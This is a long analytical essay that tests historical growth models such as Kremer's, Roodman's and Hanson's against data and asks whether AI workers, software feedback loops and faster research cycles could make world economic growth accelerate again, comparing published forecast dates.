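| 1 | 3.1 | One third | 1.03 | No, by a narrow margin |
| 1 | 3.1 | One tenth | 0.31 | Yes, easily |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | One third | 0.60 | No |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | One tenth | 0.18 | Yes, easily |

Davidson writes that models of this kind "comfortably" predict acceleration with the American estimate, but this holds only if land's share is well below a third. He rounds *β* to 3 in that passage, so at a land share of one third the product of the two is exactly 1, which gives exponential growth.

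A shortfall of 0.03 is minor, since nobody knows *β* or the ancient land share that precisely. With it, a doubling of the population would lower its growth rate by about 2%, so the rate would be almost constant. That would fit Garfinkel's suspicion that growth hardly accelerated before 1500, but it would leave the later acceleration unexplained.

The value of 3.1 only makes sense in an equation that measures technology and research the way its source does. Bloom and colleagues measure technology by its effect on total productivity, so doubling it doubles output from the same inputs, as in Kremer's model. They measure research by dividing research spending by wages, which gives something like a number of researchers. Kremer's equation also uses a number of people, so the estimate can be used there.

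Roodman's figure of 4.0 comes from dividing the same spending by consumer prices, because research in his model uses up output instead of researchers' time. Using that figure in Kremer's condition would be a mistake. In Roodman's own model, it means the loop works only if land's share is below 25%, so the loop again fails at a share of a third and works at a tenth.

The bigger problem is using twentieth-century American research to judge ancient farming. Garfinkel similarly says that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one of its main parameters is based on recent data. The numerical test doesn't refute the loop, but it means we can't be sure the loop worked. Someone who thinks landowners could claim a third of ancient output should be much less confident that it did than someone who thinks they could claim a tenth.

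### Whether fertility fell at the right time

Fertility in the richest countries began to fall around 1880, but world population growth kept rising until the late 1960s because death rates were also falling and most people lived in poorer countries, where families stayed large for much longer. The link between output and population therefore broke at different times in different countries.

The timing roughly fits the idea that falling fertility broke the loop, both in the richest countries and worldwide. Income growth in the richest countries stopped rising around 1900, soon after their fertility fell. Growth in gross world product (GWP) stopped rising in the 1960s, when world population growth peaked.

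However, the fall in fertility came too late to explain why American income growth first became steady. According to Davidson, American income per person has grown at a steady rate of about 1.8% a year since 1870, but fertility fell in 1880. Smaller families would have affected the number of researchers even later, because a child born in 1880 could not have joined a laboratory until after 1900.

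World population growth between 1880 and the 1960s is also hard to reconcile with Kremer's equation for invention, which depends on the number of people, regardless of why they are alive. Faster population growth in those decades should have meant faster technological progress, even if it came from lower death rates instead of higher output, but progress at the frontier didn't speed up in this way. The likely reply is that most of the additional people lived in countries where few had the chance to do research. In that case, the number of researchers matters more than the number of people, and fertility is only one influence on the number of researchers.

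Davidson's main argument that falling fertility broke the loop doesn't depend on the dates. In the models he examined, if population had kept responding to output throughout the twentieth century, growth would have kept accelerating, even with research getting harder as quickly as Bloom and colleagues found. If population had instead grown at a steady rate regardless of output, growth would have stopped accelerating even if research had become harder much more slowly. He concludes that the break between output and population was the decisive change.

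This argument is sound for the models, but it assumes a workforce that can grow at any speed, which human populations can't. Suppose the world's population had kept growing at 3% a year, roughly the American rate in the 1820s. With *λ* at 1 and *β* at 3.1, technology would eventually have improved by just under 1% a year. If capital received a third of income, income per person would have grown by about 1.5% a year and total output by 4.5%, which is faster than today's growth but far from explosive.

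Falling fertility might explain why the world economy now grows at about 3% a year instead of 4.5%, but it can't by itself explain why growth isn't 30%, because no birth rate could have raised it that high. Davidson's counterfactual fits a workforce of machines better than it fits twentieth-century families.

### Other reasons why growth stopped accelerating

Research may be getting harder faster than it used to. Jones's model of the past 25,000 years uses a *β* of about 0.5, while modern American data give 3.1. If both figures are right for their periods, research began getting harder much faster at some point, and that alone could have slowed growth.

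Davidson thinks this was probably not the decisive factor, since at either value growth accelerates when labour responds to output and settles down when it doesn't. But this depends partly on what research needs. In Jones's model, people do all the research, so losing the link between output and population is enough to end the acceleration. In Roodman's model, output also pays for research directly, through laboratories and equipment, so a richer economy can speed up its research without more people.

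Falling fertility would end the acceleration in Roodman's model only if *β* were above 1.67, assuming that capital receives 40% of income. But Roodman's fit to data since 10,000 BCE implies a *β* of only 0.8, so growth should have kept accelerating after fertility fell. Davidson argues that such a low value can't be right for modern times because growth did stop accelerating. He notes that data since 1000 CE give 2.3, and that the lower figure may include one-off improvements, such as better institutions for research.

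That answer is reasonable, but it makes the original account somewhat less simple. If *β* rose from 0.8 in the distant past to 4.0 in the twentieth century, then both that rise and the fall in fertility were needed to stop growth from accelerating. Growth would have kept accelerating if *β* had stayed at 0.8, even with lower fertility, or if population had still responded to output, even with the higher *β*. Neither change would then clearly be the real cause.

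The record of research employment also makes it hard to blame falling fertility alone. American research effort has grown by 4.3% a year since the 1930s, about twice the peak growth rate of world population, yet economic growth didn't rise. Davidson finds the lack of acceleration in rich countries especially surprising for this reason. As the number of researchers rose, each contributed less to the growth rate.

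The rising share of people working in research was one of several sources of growth that can't continue forever. Davidson cites work by John Fernald and Charles Jones, who attribute 58% of growth in American income per person since 1950 to this rising share and 20% to better education. Another study attributes at least 20% to better use of talent, as women and Black Americans gained access to jobs that had been closed to them. These studies use different methods, so their percentages can overlap and shouldn't be added together.

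Such gains can't explain why growth stopped accelerating, because they were raising it at the time, but they do explain why it didn't slow down sooner. If income per person grows by 2% a year and 78% of that comes from research employment and education, growth would be only about 0.4% a year without them. Davidson cites a 2017 projection by Kruse-Andersen in which American-style growth averages 0.45% a year until 2100. The end of one-off gains therefore explains a slowdown in recent decades better than it explains the steady growth that began in the nineteenth century.

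A shift towards services could slow growth even if no industry became less inventive. Davidson describes this happening with farming. As farms became more productive, people had enough food and spent a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in farming added little to total growth. The same can happen to manufacturing.

Suppose productivity rises by 3% a year in farming and manufacturing but only 0.5% in services. If services grow from 40% of spending to 80%, overall productivity growth falls from 2% to 1%, even though it hasn't slowed in either part of the economy. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

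The shift to services probably matters, but there are two reasons to doubt that it is the main cause. Workers were already leaving farms during the industrial revolution, when growth was rising. And a change in what people buy can't explain why ideas are getting harder to find wherever Bloom and colleagues look, including within a single product such as computer chips.

The industrial revolution may instead have been a single slow step from one growth rate to another. In that case no loop broke, and growth stopped rising because the step was complete. This explanation doesn't depend on falling fertility, and it is consistent with steady American growth from 1870. But it doesn't explain why the new rate was about 2% a year per person in the richest countries. Semi-endogenous growth theory at least connects that rate to the number of researchers and the difficulty of research.

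Falling fertility plausibly helps explain why growth stopped accelerating, especially the fall in world growth since the 1960s. The evidence that it was the sole cause is much weaker. Davidson himself says it is reasonable to be uncertain about why the acceleration ended.

### What each cause would mean for AI

If growth stopped accelerating mainly because higher output no longer led to a larger population, AI workers would restore the link between output and the number of workers. An economy could build more of them as it grew, without waiting for children to grow up. In this case, history most strongly supports expecting growth to accelerate again.

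If the industrial revolution was a completed step, there is no broken loop for AI to restore. AI might still cause another step or start a new acceleration, but the argument for either would have to rest on models of automation and evidence about AI itself.

The end of one-off gains would matter less with AI researchers, because the share of people in research has a ceiling but the number of AI researchers could keep rising with the supply of computers. If the shift to services was the main cause, AI would have to do the work of nurses, teachers and waiters, or raise their productivity. Making software and factory goods cheaper would only reduce their share of spending further.

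If diminishing returns to research caused the slowdown, more AI researchers would help less. Permanently doubling the number of researchers eventually makes technology 2^(*λ*/*β*) times as good as it would otherwise have been. If *λ* is 1, technology ends up four times as good with Jones's *β* of 0.5, but only 25% better with the modern American estimate of 3.1.

Growth could still accelerate if AI took over all work, including research. If land and other fixed resources receive 5% of income, the condition for acceleration holds for any *β* below 20. But the acceleration would be gradual. Going from 3% growth to 30% would take 17 doublings with a *β* of 3.1 and about eight with a *β* of 0.5.

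## How AI labour differs from a growing population

The models so far treat an AI worker as an extra person made in a factory. But AI systems can multiply much faster than people, sometimes without an increase in output, and later systems can be better at the work than earlier ones. If these differences matter enough, AI would start a different loop from the one that falling fertility interrupted.

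### Fast copies and slow chips

A child takes about two decades to become a worker. If every woman had eight children who survived to adulthood, and had them at 25 on average, the population would quadruple every 25 years, or grow 5.7% a year. The old loop could never have added people much faster than that, however much food there was.

A company that has trained one AI researcher can start another as soon as a chip is free to run it. Each new copy begins with everything the first one learned, as Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. The copies can also share code and experimental results without years of schooling.

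The workforce could therefore be very large from the first day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate its size from tokens, the fragments of words that AI models read and write. OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens a day, and an AI system uses about 500,000 on a research task that would take a person up to eight hours. That is enough for 20 million such tasks a day, which the paper equates to 20 million researchers. Its range is 2 million to 200 million, assuming that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than today's.

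AI copies can be started quickly only while there are chips to run them on. Chan and colleagues note that better hardware usually requires manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Even so, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year.

Growth that fast can't continue unless the whole economy speeds up too. If spending on AI chips began at 1% of world output and tripled every year, it would take up all of world output in just over four years. Cheaper chips would delay that point, but eventually chip production could grow only as fast as the economy that pays for it. Output therefore limits an AI workforce that depends on new chips, much as the harvest limited the human population.

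### More workers from the same chips

Suppose engineers halve the computation needed to run an AI researcher. The same chips can then run twice as many. The human equivalent would be a discovery that let people live and work just as well on half the food. Better farming also supported more people, but only by producing a larger harvest. In Kremer's equations, needing less food would lower subsistence income, *m*, which Kremer holds constant.

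In the software-only loop, a fixed stock of chips takes the place of land in Kremer's model, and only better methods let it support more AI workers. The loop needs *λ* to be greater than *β*, which is Kremer's condition with land's share of output set to 1. This condition is much harder to meet than Kremer's for any given *β*, so whether the loop meets it depends on how quickly AI research gets harder.

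Chan and colleagues calculate how fast the loop might run, using estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made for three areas of AI research. Those estimates average 1.40 for *λ* and 1.01 for *β*. With these values, each doubling of software quality multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, software progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year's progress at the old pace would then take five weeks. The doubling times add up to about 19 months, when software quality becomes infinite in the equation.

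A *λ* of 1.40 is odd, since economists usually assume it is at most 1. If *λ* is 1 and the ratio of *λ* to *β* stays the same, reaching the tenfold speed takes about 23 months instead of 17, which hardly changes the conclusion. The uncertainty in the ratio matters far more, because the loop would die out if the ratio were below 1. The 90% ranges for the three areas are roughly 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so the first two include such values.

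Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* also finds that AI software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. It concludes that the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce far more advanced ones within months, on existing chips. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50%, compared with about 65% for improvements in chip technology and about 80% for producing more chips.

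There is a good reason to suspect that the historical estimates are too high. AI software improved while computing power was also growing very quickly, and some of the improvements work only at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which methods for the first stage of training became 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. They illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

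capability = *T* × the smaller of *A* and *T*

Here *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used for training. Once *A* exceeds *T*, better algorithms achieve nothing until computing power increases. Under this assumption, a software-only loop would soon stop, even though past data had made it look strong.

The need for chips to test ideas could also stop a software-only explosion. Chan and colleagues report that the limited evidence rules one out if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they must. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but a method that works on a small model may still fail on a large one.

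### Workers who become more capable

In Kremer's model, each person's inventiveness, *θ*, is constant. Schooling and better health have raised what people can do, but slowly. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate that the productivity of capital at given tasks has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than the productivity of labour. Over 50 years, that difference raises the productivity of machines more than fourfold relative to that of labour. If AI systems did the inventing, the inventors would be among these fast-improving machines.

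Most models count better software as more workers of the same ability, because a task's computation is easier to measure than a system's intelligence. Ord says that this describes a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making their successors cleverer. Leaving out these gains in ability could matter a lot, because perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius.

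A large AI workforce could also be less inventive than a human one of the same size, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones, but says they are much less varied today.

AI systems could get better at AI research without getting better at anything else. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. AI systems might improve rapidly at tasks whose results a computer can check, such as making code run faster, but slowly at messier work. Software progress could then accelerate with little effect on gross world product (GWP). This could not have happened in the old loop, because people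 had to eat, so their numbers could grow only if output did.

### A condition for several kinds of research

The software-only loop leaves out chips, and the one-sector model does not separate improving software from improving everything else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines the two models. In the combined model, research in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, an account of the work for general readers in World Commerce Review, explains that AI labour creates feedback in many places where today's economy has none.

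A simplified version of their condition follows from the effects of a 1% increase in the AI workforce. It assumes that *λ* is 1, the human population is constant and capital receives a third of income. The AI workforce is the number of chips multiplied by their quality and by the efficiency of the software. If AI does a share *f* of the tasks in an activity, a 1% larger AI workforce raises research effort in that activity by *f* percent, and technology there eventually rises by *f*/*β* percent.

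Better software and hardware enlarge the workforce directly. General technology and automated production enlarge it by raising output, which pays for more chips. Adding up the four effects gives the strength of the whole loop:

*f*(software) / *β*(software) + *f*(hardware) / *β*(hardware) + *f*(general) / (*β*(general) × 2/3) + *f*(production)

Growth accelerates if the sum is greater than 1, because each 1% added to the workforce then leads to a further increase of more than 1%. The 2/3 is labour's share of income. It appears because better technology also leads people to accumulate more ordinary capital, which raises output further.

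The table uses Davidson and colleagues' values of *β*, which are about 1 for software, 0.2 for hardware and 3.1 for general research. They take the last value from Bloom and colleagues.

| Activity | *β* | Strength if AI does all of it | Share AI must do for this activity alone to reach 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Hardware research | 0.2 | 5 | 20% |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.48 | Not possible |
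| Production | – | 1 | 100% |

The full total is 7.48, so AI would need to do 1/7.48, or 13%, of the tasks in every activity. If AI worked only on software and hardware research, it would need to do 1/6, or 17%, of the tasks in each. For hardware research alone, the threshold is 20%. Davidson and colleagues report the same thresholds, so the simplified sum captures the main part of their result.

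These thresholds sound implausibly low, mostly because *β* for hardware is only 0.2. That value means chip research has been extremely productive, as it was during the decades of Moore's law, when the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. If *β* for hardware were 0.4, the threshold for automation in every activity would rise from 13% to 20%, and the threshold for hardware research alone would rise from 20% to 40%. If chips reached a physical limit and stopped improving, AI would have to do 40% of the tasks in each of the other activities.

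The calculation also makes the generous assumption that automated tasks keep their weight however cheap they become. A thousand times as many AI researchers doing a fifth of the work would then make research about four times as productive, even with no more people to do the other four fifths.

In a simulation that Davidson and colleagues fitted to recent AI progress, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the tasks elsewhere, and the model reaches infinity within six years. Full automation of software research contributes exactly 1 to the sum, which alone would give steady exponential growth. The 5% elsewhere adds 0.32, of which 0.25 comes from hardware research, and this raises the sum to 1.32, so growth accelerates.

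### The bottleneck objection

Many economists expect AI to have much smaller effects because they think a few slow tasks, which they call weak links, would hold back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) gives the example of computers that invert matrices extremely fast while a person still decides which matrix to invert. He thinks growth would not speed up until machines had taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

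If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, making one task free and unlimited raises output by only about that task's share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so unlimited free software would make the country about 2% richer. As automated tasks get cheaper, their share of total spending falls, but the 13% threshold depends on that share staying fixed.

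The same thing can happen inside research. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) identifies three things that determine how much AI speeds up a field: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A research project with 100 days of work, in which each step must wait for the one before, illustrates how these interact.

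| Share of the work AI does | AI's speed compared with a person | Days the project takes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 times | 28 | 3.6 times |
| 80% | 1,000 times | 20.1 | 5 times |
| 95% | 10 times | 14.5 | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 1,000 times | 5.1 | 20 times |

Once AI does 80% of the work, giving it another 15% of the work helps more than making it a hundred times faster. These figures depend heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks were one half, and people could move to the remaining tasks, AI doing 80% of the work could produce at most a 25-fold speed-up instead of a fivefold one.

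Jones and Tonetti built weak links into a model of both production and research and fitted it to American data. They found that automation accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of a talk they gave. Automation has been important for decades without making growth explode. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites their paper's forecasts that output would be only 4% higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

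The same model gives very different results under other assumptions. In its fastest scenario, every kind of technology improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner. So the disagreement is more about how long weak links will last than about whether they exist.

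Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Automating another task is a research problem, which AI can help to solve. If people do 20% of the work in a project like the one in the table, and AI does the rest almost instantly, research runs at five times its original speed. If AI then takes over half the remaining human work, research runs at ten times its original speed, and another halving raises that to 20 times.

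Each time AI halves the share of research work that people must do, research becomes twice as fast. Whether these doublings come faster over time depends on how much research each halving requires. If every halving requires the same amount, the first might take a year, the next six months and the one after that three months. If each requires twice as much research as the last, each still takes a year. If the requirement grows faster than that, each halving takes longer than the last. And if people always have to do the last 2% of the work, research never becomes more than 50 times as fast.

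The reply is therefore mathematically correct, but it assumes an answer to the disputed question. The tasks that AI takes over last will probably be the hardest to automate. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, accept that nobody has data on which tasks would stay difficult or how much they would constrain progress. A 50-fold speed-up in research would still transform the economy, so a permanent bottleneck is more likely to limit an explosion than to prevent one.

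### How long one trip round the loop takes

Equations like Kremer's and Davidson's leave out the delays that Roodman pointed to. A developer has to design, train and deploy an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each cycle takes its generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can reach infinity at a finite date.

His example is a quantity *A* whose rate of increase equals its own square. If *A* starts at 1 and feedback is continuous, it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity after one year. If feedback instead comes in discrete steps, each trip round the loop adds *A*² to *A*. The table compares a loop that always takes a year with one that takes a year the first time and then half as long as the previous trip each time.

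| Trips completed | Value of *A* | Date if every trip takes a year | Date if each trip takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | Year 1 | Year 1 |
| 2 | 6 | Year 2 | Year 1.5 |
| 3 | 42 | Year 3 | Year 1.75 |
| 4 | 1,806 | Year 4 | Year 1.875 |
| 5 | 3,263,442 | Year 5 | Year 1.94 |

If each trip takes a year, *A* grows doubly exponentially, like a quantity that squares every 20 years. It stays finite because only a finite number of trips can happen before any date. In the fifth year, *A* doubles about once a month on average, even though each trip still takes a full year.

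If each trip takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and *A* reaches infinity at the end of the second year. The size of each step hardly matters, since *A* would reach infinity on the same date if each trip added only 1. But the lengths of the trips must add up to a finite total. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher who puzzled over infinitely many steps in a finite time. Trips that took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on would shrink too slowly to meet it. A thousand of them would take 7.5 years, a million would take 14.4, and the total would keep growing without limit.

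Computing might meet the condition. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who kept Moore's law going. Each doubling of computer speed would make them think twice as fast and so halve the time to the next doubling. If the first doubling took two years, all of them together would take four years. The population loop has no equivalent, because more food never halved the time children took to grow up.

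Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could approach zero. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Improving the first stage of a model's training takes months, and AI systems can revise the software tools around a model in seconds. But the fastest changes improve only a small part of the system, and the possible improvements would soon run out. Training runs alone can last three months or more. Developers could shorten them or keep improving one model after its main training, but some minimum time would remain.

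If there is such a minimum, and each trip improves AI by the same percentage, Ord expects AI to improve at first at a steady rate set by human researchers. As AI takes over their work, each trip would get shorter and the growth rate would climb. Once the trips couldn't get any shorter, growth would settle at a much faster exponential rate, and AI capability would eventually level off as improvements ran out. Ord's account is about AI capability, but if output followed the same path, the result would look much like one of Hanson's growth modes. An ideas feedback loop would then have produced the jump to a new, roughly constant growth rate that the new-regime view predicts.

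Trammell finds another way for this to happen. More researchers speed up progress only if they can divide the work between them. However many engineers joined a robot factory, they couldn't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to design, install and test each change before trying the next. Kremer's equation leaves out this limit. The omission made little difference when the number of inventors grew by 1% a year or less, but it could matter a great deal if the number grew a hundredfold in a few years.

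In Trammell's model, technology for working in parallel, such as better simulators or ways to coordinate teams of AI agents, has to improve too. If it improves as fast as the effective number of researchers, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly but still faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it is slower still, automated research might raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. Researchers have barely begun to measure which case applies. The model therefore weakens the usual argument from past data, which depends on patterns seen with thousands of researchers also holding with billions.

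The six-year simulation and the 19-month software loop both leave out generation time, so they are probably too fast near the end, when the next doubling would take less time than training a model. They are more useful as evidence that growth could accelerate for some years than as predictions of where the acceleration would stop.

### Which differences make a new loop

Kremer's equations help to distinguish a faster version of the old feedback loop from a new growth regime. Producing workers more quickly only speeds up the loop. Machines that a factory can build within months even fit Kremer's assumption of instant adjustment better than people did. An economy that grows by spending part of its output on chips and robots has the same loop that operated before the demographic transition.

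Software that needs less computation adds AI workers without adding output. Kremer would have had to let subsistence income fall as technology improved to describe this. Rising ability would make *θ* grow with technology instead of staying constant. Both mechanisms are new, as is a generation time that shortens as the workers get faster. Better chips are partly new because they make each AI worker cheaper, as though raising a child took less food every year, but somebody still has to build the chips.

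The new mechanisms also account for most of the feedback in the model by Davidson and colleagues. Software and hardware research contribute 6 of the 7.48 units of strength in the simplified sum, or 80%. General research and production contribute the other 1.48. This part resembles the old loop, and by itself it would accelerate growth only after AI had taken over about two thirds of both general research and production.

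History can therefore support only part of the case for explosive growth. The estimates of *β* for software and hardware come from a few decades of progress in computing, and records of ancient populations cannot confirm or refute them. Someone who accepts Kremer's account of the past would still need separate evidence that the software loop works.

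## How fast and how soon growth would rise on each view

In Roodman's model, growth keeps rising until output becomes infinite, at a median date of 2047. In Hanson's models, the world economy settles into a new doubling time of between nine days and four years, and the possible dates for the change range from 1963 to 2162. Because a date for infinite output is hard to compare with a date for a new regime, the first year of 30% growth is a more useful measure. Davidson reports that this year is 2043 in Roodman's model.

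Other forecasts use the same two approaches. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2000) found that population and output had both grown as if they would become infinite around 2052. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message to a mailing list, Hanson (1998) suggested that a faster growth mode might arrive within 50 years. He returned to the subject in *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008).

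| Forecast | Speed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Rises until output is infinite | Median 2047 |
| Davidson, from Roodman's model | 30% a year and rising | Median 2043, 80% range 2034 to 2065 |
| Johansen and Sornette | Rises until output is infinite | 2042 to 2062 |
| Hanson, 1998 | Doubles every one month to four years | By about 2048 |
| Hanson, 2000, sum of exponentials | Doubles every three weeks to four years | 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162 |
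| Hanson, 2000, CES model | Doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks | 1976, 1996, 2067, 2072, 2075 or 2120 |
| IEEE Spectrum, 2008 | Doubles every week to a month | Overdue, or about 2075 |

Economists usually forecast far slower growth. In a survey that Davidson cites, experts predicted on average that output per person would grow 2.1% a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%. But the experts saw growth figures only for the twentieth century, and the survey didn't mention advanced AI.

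### Where 2047 comes from

Roodman started the fitted equation from output in 2019 and added random shocks. In half of the possible paths, output becomes infinite by 2047. The 95% margin of error on that median is 16 years either way, which covers uncertainty from fitting the equation to the data but not the possibility that the equation is wrong. Within the model, the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69, which implies more confidence than anyone should have about the world economy.

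Without shocks, the equation reaches 30% growth about six years before output becomes infinite, so the medians of 2043 and 2047 roughly agree. The choice of data makes a larger difference:

| Data | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 2047 |
| Output since 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 2073 |
| Output since 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 2041 |
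| Output since 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 2060 |
| Preferred data, ending in 2000 | 2031 |
| De Long's output estimates, ending in 2000 | 2022 |
| World population | 2175 |
| Income per person in France | 2065 |

The population date is more than a century later than the others. Roodman thinks the likely cause is the fall in fertility, which has slowed population growth much more than output growth.

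The median forecast date for the expected explosion also moved from 2031, using data up to 2000, to 2047, using data up to 2019. The explosion was only three years closer after those 19 years because output grew by less than 4% a year, well below the rate in the equation.

AI Impacts found similar instability when it extrapolated from different periods. Extrapolating from growth between about 1 and 500 CE put infinite output somewhere between 1700 and 2000, while growth between 500 and 1000 CE put it at about 2100. Growth between 1300 and 1950 put it in the late twentieth century, which has already passed without it happening.

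Chance events can move the date when output explodes by thousands of years if the forecast starts far enough back. Starting from 10,000 BCE, Roodman's model gives a median date of 1527. In a set of 20 simulated histories, output explodes by 3000 BCE in one, but still hasn't exploded by 5000 CE in others.

Roodman uses the model mainly as a reason to take extreme outcomes seriously, including collapse. In one simulation, natural resources slowly renew themselves but economic activity uses them up. As output starts to explode, the resources run out and output falls to zero.

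In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman adds that even a little trust in the model makes the expected value of future output infinite. Any average that includes an infinite value is infinite, however unlikely that value is, so this result is little evidence of how likely an explosion is. Someone who gives the model a 1% chance of being right should still put most of their probability on ordinary growth.

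### How Hanson estimates speed

Hanson assumes the next change of growth mode will resemble the earlier ones. He divides the doubling time of the industrial economy by the factor by which growth sped up at each earlier change. To get one more example, he adds a mode before hunting, in which the largest animal brains doubled in size about every 34 million years. He accepts that brain size is not obviously a form of economic output.

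| Past change | Speed-up, sum | Next doubling time, sum | Speed-up, CES | Next doubling time, CES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain growth to hunting | 150 times | 5 weeks | 160 times | 2.1 weeks |
| Hunting to farming | 270 times | 3 weeks | 240 times | 1.3 weeks |
| Farming to the unidentified mode | 15 times | 1 year | – | – |
| Unidentified mode to industry | 4 times | 4 years | – | – |
| Farming to industry | – | – | 150 times | 2.3 weeks |

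The projected doubling times for the economy range from four years to 2.3 weeks. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19% a year, which is below the threshold for explosive growth. One that doubles every 2.3 weeks grows almost seven-million-fold in a year.

Both of the slower estimates depend on the unidentified mode, which may be an artefact of the simple sum of exponentials. If we leave that mode out and compare farming directly with industry, the same sum gives a 57-fold speed-up and a next doubling time of about three months.

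Hanson remarks on how precise the CES estimates look, but there are only three of them, and one is based on data about animal brains. They also start from an industrial doubling time of 6.3 years, which the world economy has never reached. The doubling that ended in 2019 took 19 years. Applying the same speed-ups to 19 years gives a next doubling time of about four to seven weeks.

The same problem affects the 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, which gives a current doubling time of about 15 years and past speed-ups of 60 to 250 times, then forecasts a doubling time of between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. A current doubling time of 6.3 years would give a range much closer to the published one.

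### Why the dates are less reliable

Hanson estimates when the next growth mode will begin by assuming that industry will double world output about as many times as an earlier mode did. Three of the resulting dates, 1963, 1976 and 1996, had already passed when he published them. The later dates span 130 years, partly because he counts the doublings in more than one way.

The 2008 article uses a simpler method, counting how many times output doubled in each growth mode. Output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven times under farming, and had doubled ten times under industry by 2008. On that comparison, the next mode is overdue. If the industrial mode instead lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brain size did, the next change would come around 2075.

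Hanson's test on data up to 1900 supports the same conclusion. The CES model got industry's speed right but put its date 40 years too late. This was easier than forecasting the next mode, because industry was already well under way in 1900, so the data included its growth.

A harder test is to forecast industrial growth from hunting and farming alone. Suppose someone in 1700 had known the figures in IEEE Spectrum for those two modes. Growth had sped up 250-fold from hunting to farming, so they would have expected a similar speedup to cut farming's doubling time of 900 years to 3.6 years. Hanson puts the actual figure at about 15 years. They would also have expected farming to last for nine doublings, as hunting had, and so would have predicted the change to industry about 1,800 years too late.

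Hanson's method would have gotten the speed wrong by a factor of four and the date wrong by two doublings. At 3% growth, a two-doubling error today would shift the date of the next growth mode by about 46 years. This is only one test, but it suggests that Hanson's speeds are very rough estimates and his dates are even rougher.

The estimated chance of another change in growth mode also depends heavily on whether we count time in years or in doublings of output, as a commenter on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* pointed out. On Hanson's 2008 figures, there have been two such changes in about two million years, which suggests a 0.01% chance of another in any given century. The same two changes came in 26 doublings, and a century of 3% growth contains about 4.3 doublings, so counting this way gives a chance of about 29%. Christiano prefers to count doublings because past accelerations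 have come closer together as growth has risen. That is reasonable, but two examples are too few to give much confidence in either figure.

### Two ways to resume the old trend

Roodman's dates assume that the loop is already running. Davidson says we should not trust such models unless AI can replace human workers, so it is more useful to ask how long growth would take to reach 30% once AI can replace them.

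"Resuming the old trend" could mean that growth restarts from its present rate and then accelerates as it used to. It could also mean that growth first returns to the rate the old curve gives for an economy of today's size. In the growth equation, *g* = *s* × *Y*^*B*, the number of years that growth takes to rise from *g*₁ to *g*₂ is:

(1/*g*₁ − 1/*g*₂) / *B*

The growth rates here are continuously compounded, meaning that growth adds to itself at every moment. A continuous rate of 30% raises output by 35% over a year, and a rate of 69% doubles it. The calculations below are illustrations, not forecasts.

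With *B* at 0.55, growth that restarts from 3% takes about 55 years to reach 30%. If growth first returns to the curve, it starts at about 6.5% and takes about 22 years. The 6.5% comes from the curve's date for infinite output, 2047. An economy 28 years from that date must be growing at 1 divided by (0.55 × 28). Roodman's equation gives about 7% directly, and the random shocks account for the difference.

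The gap is so large because most of the time passes while growth is still slow. Growth takes 33 years to rise from 3% to 6.5%, but only 22 more to reach 30%.

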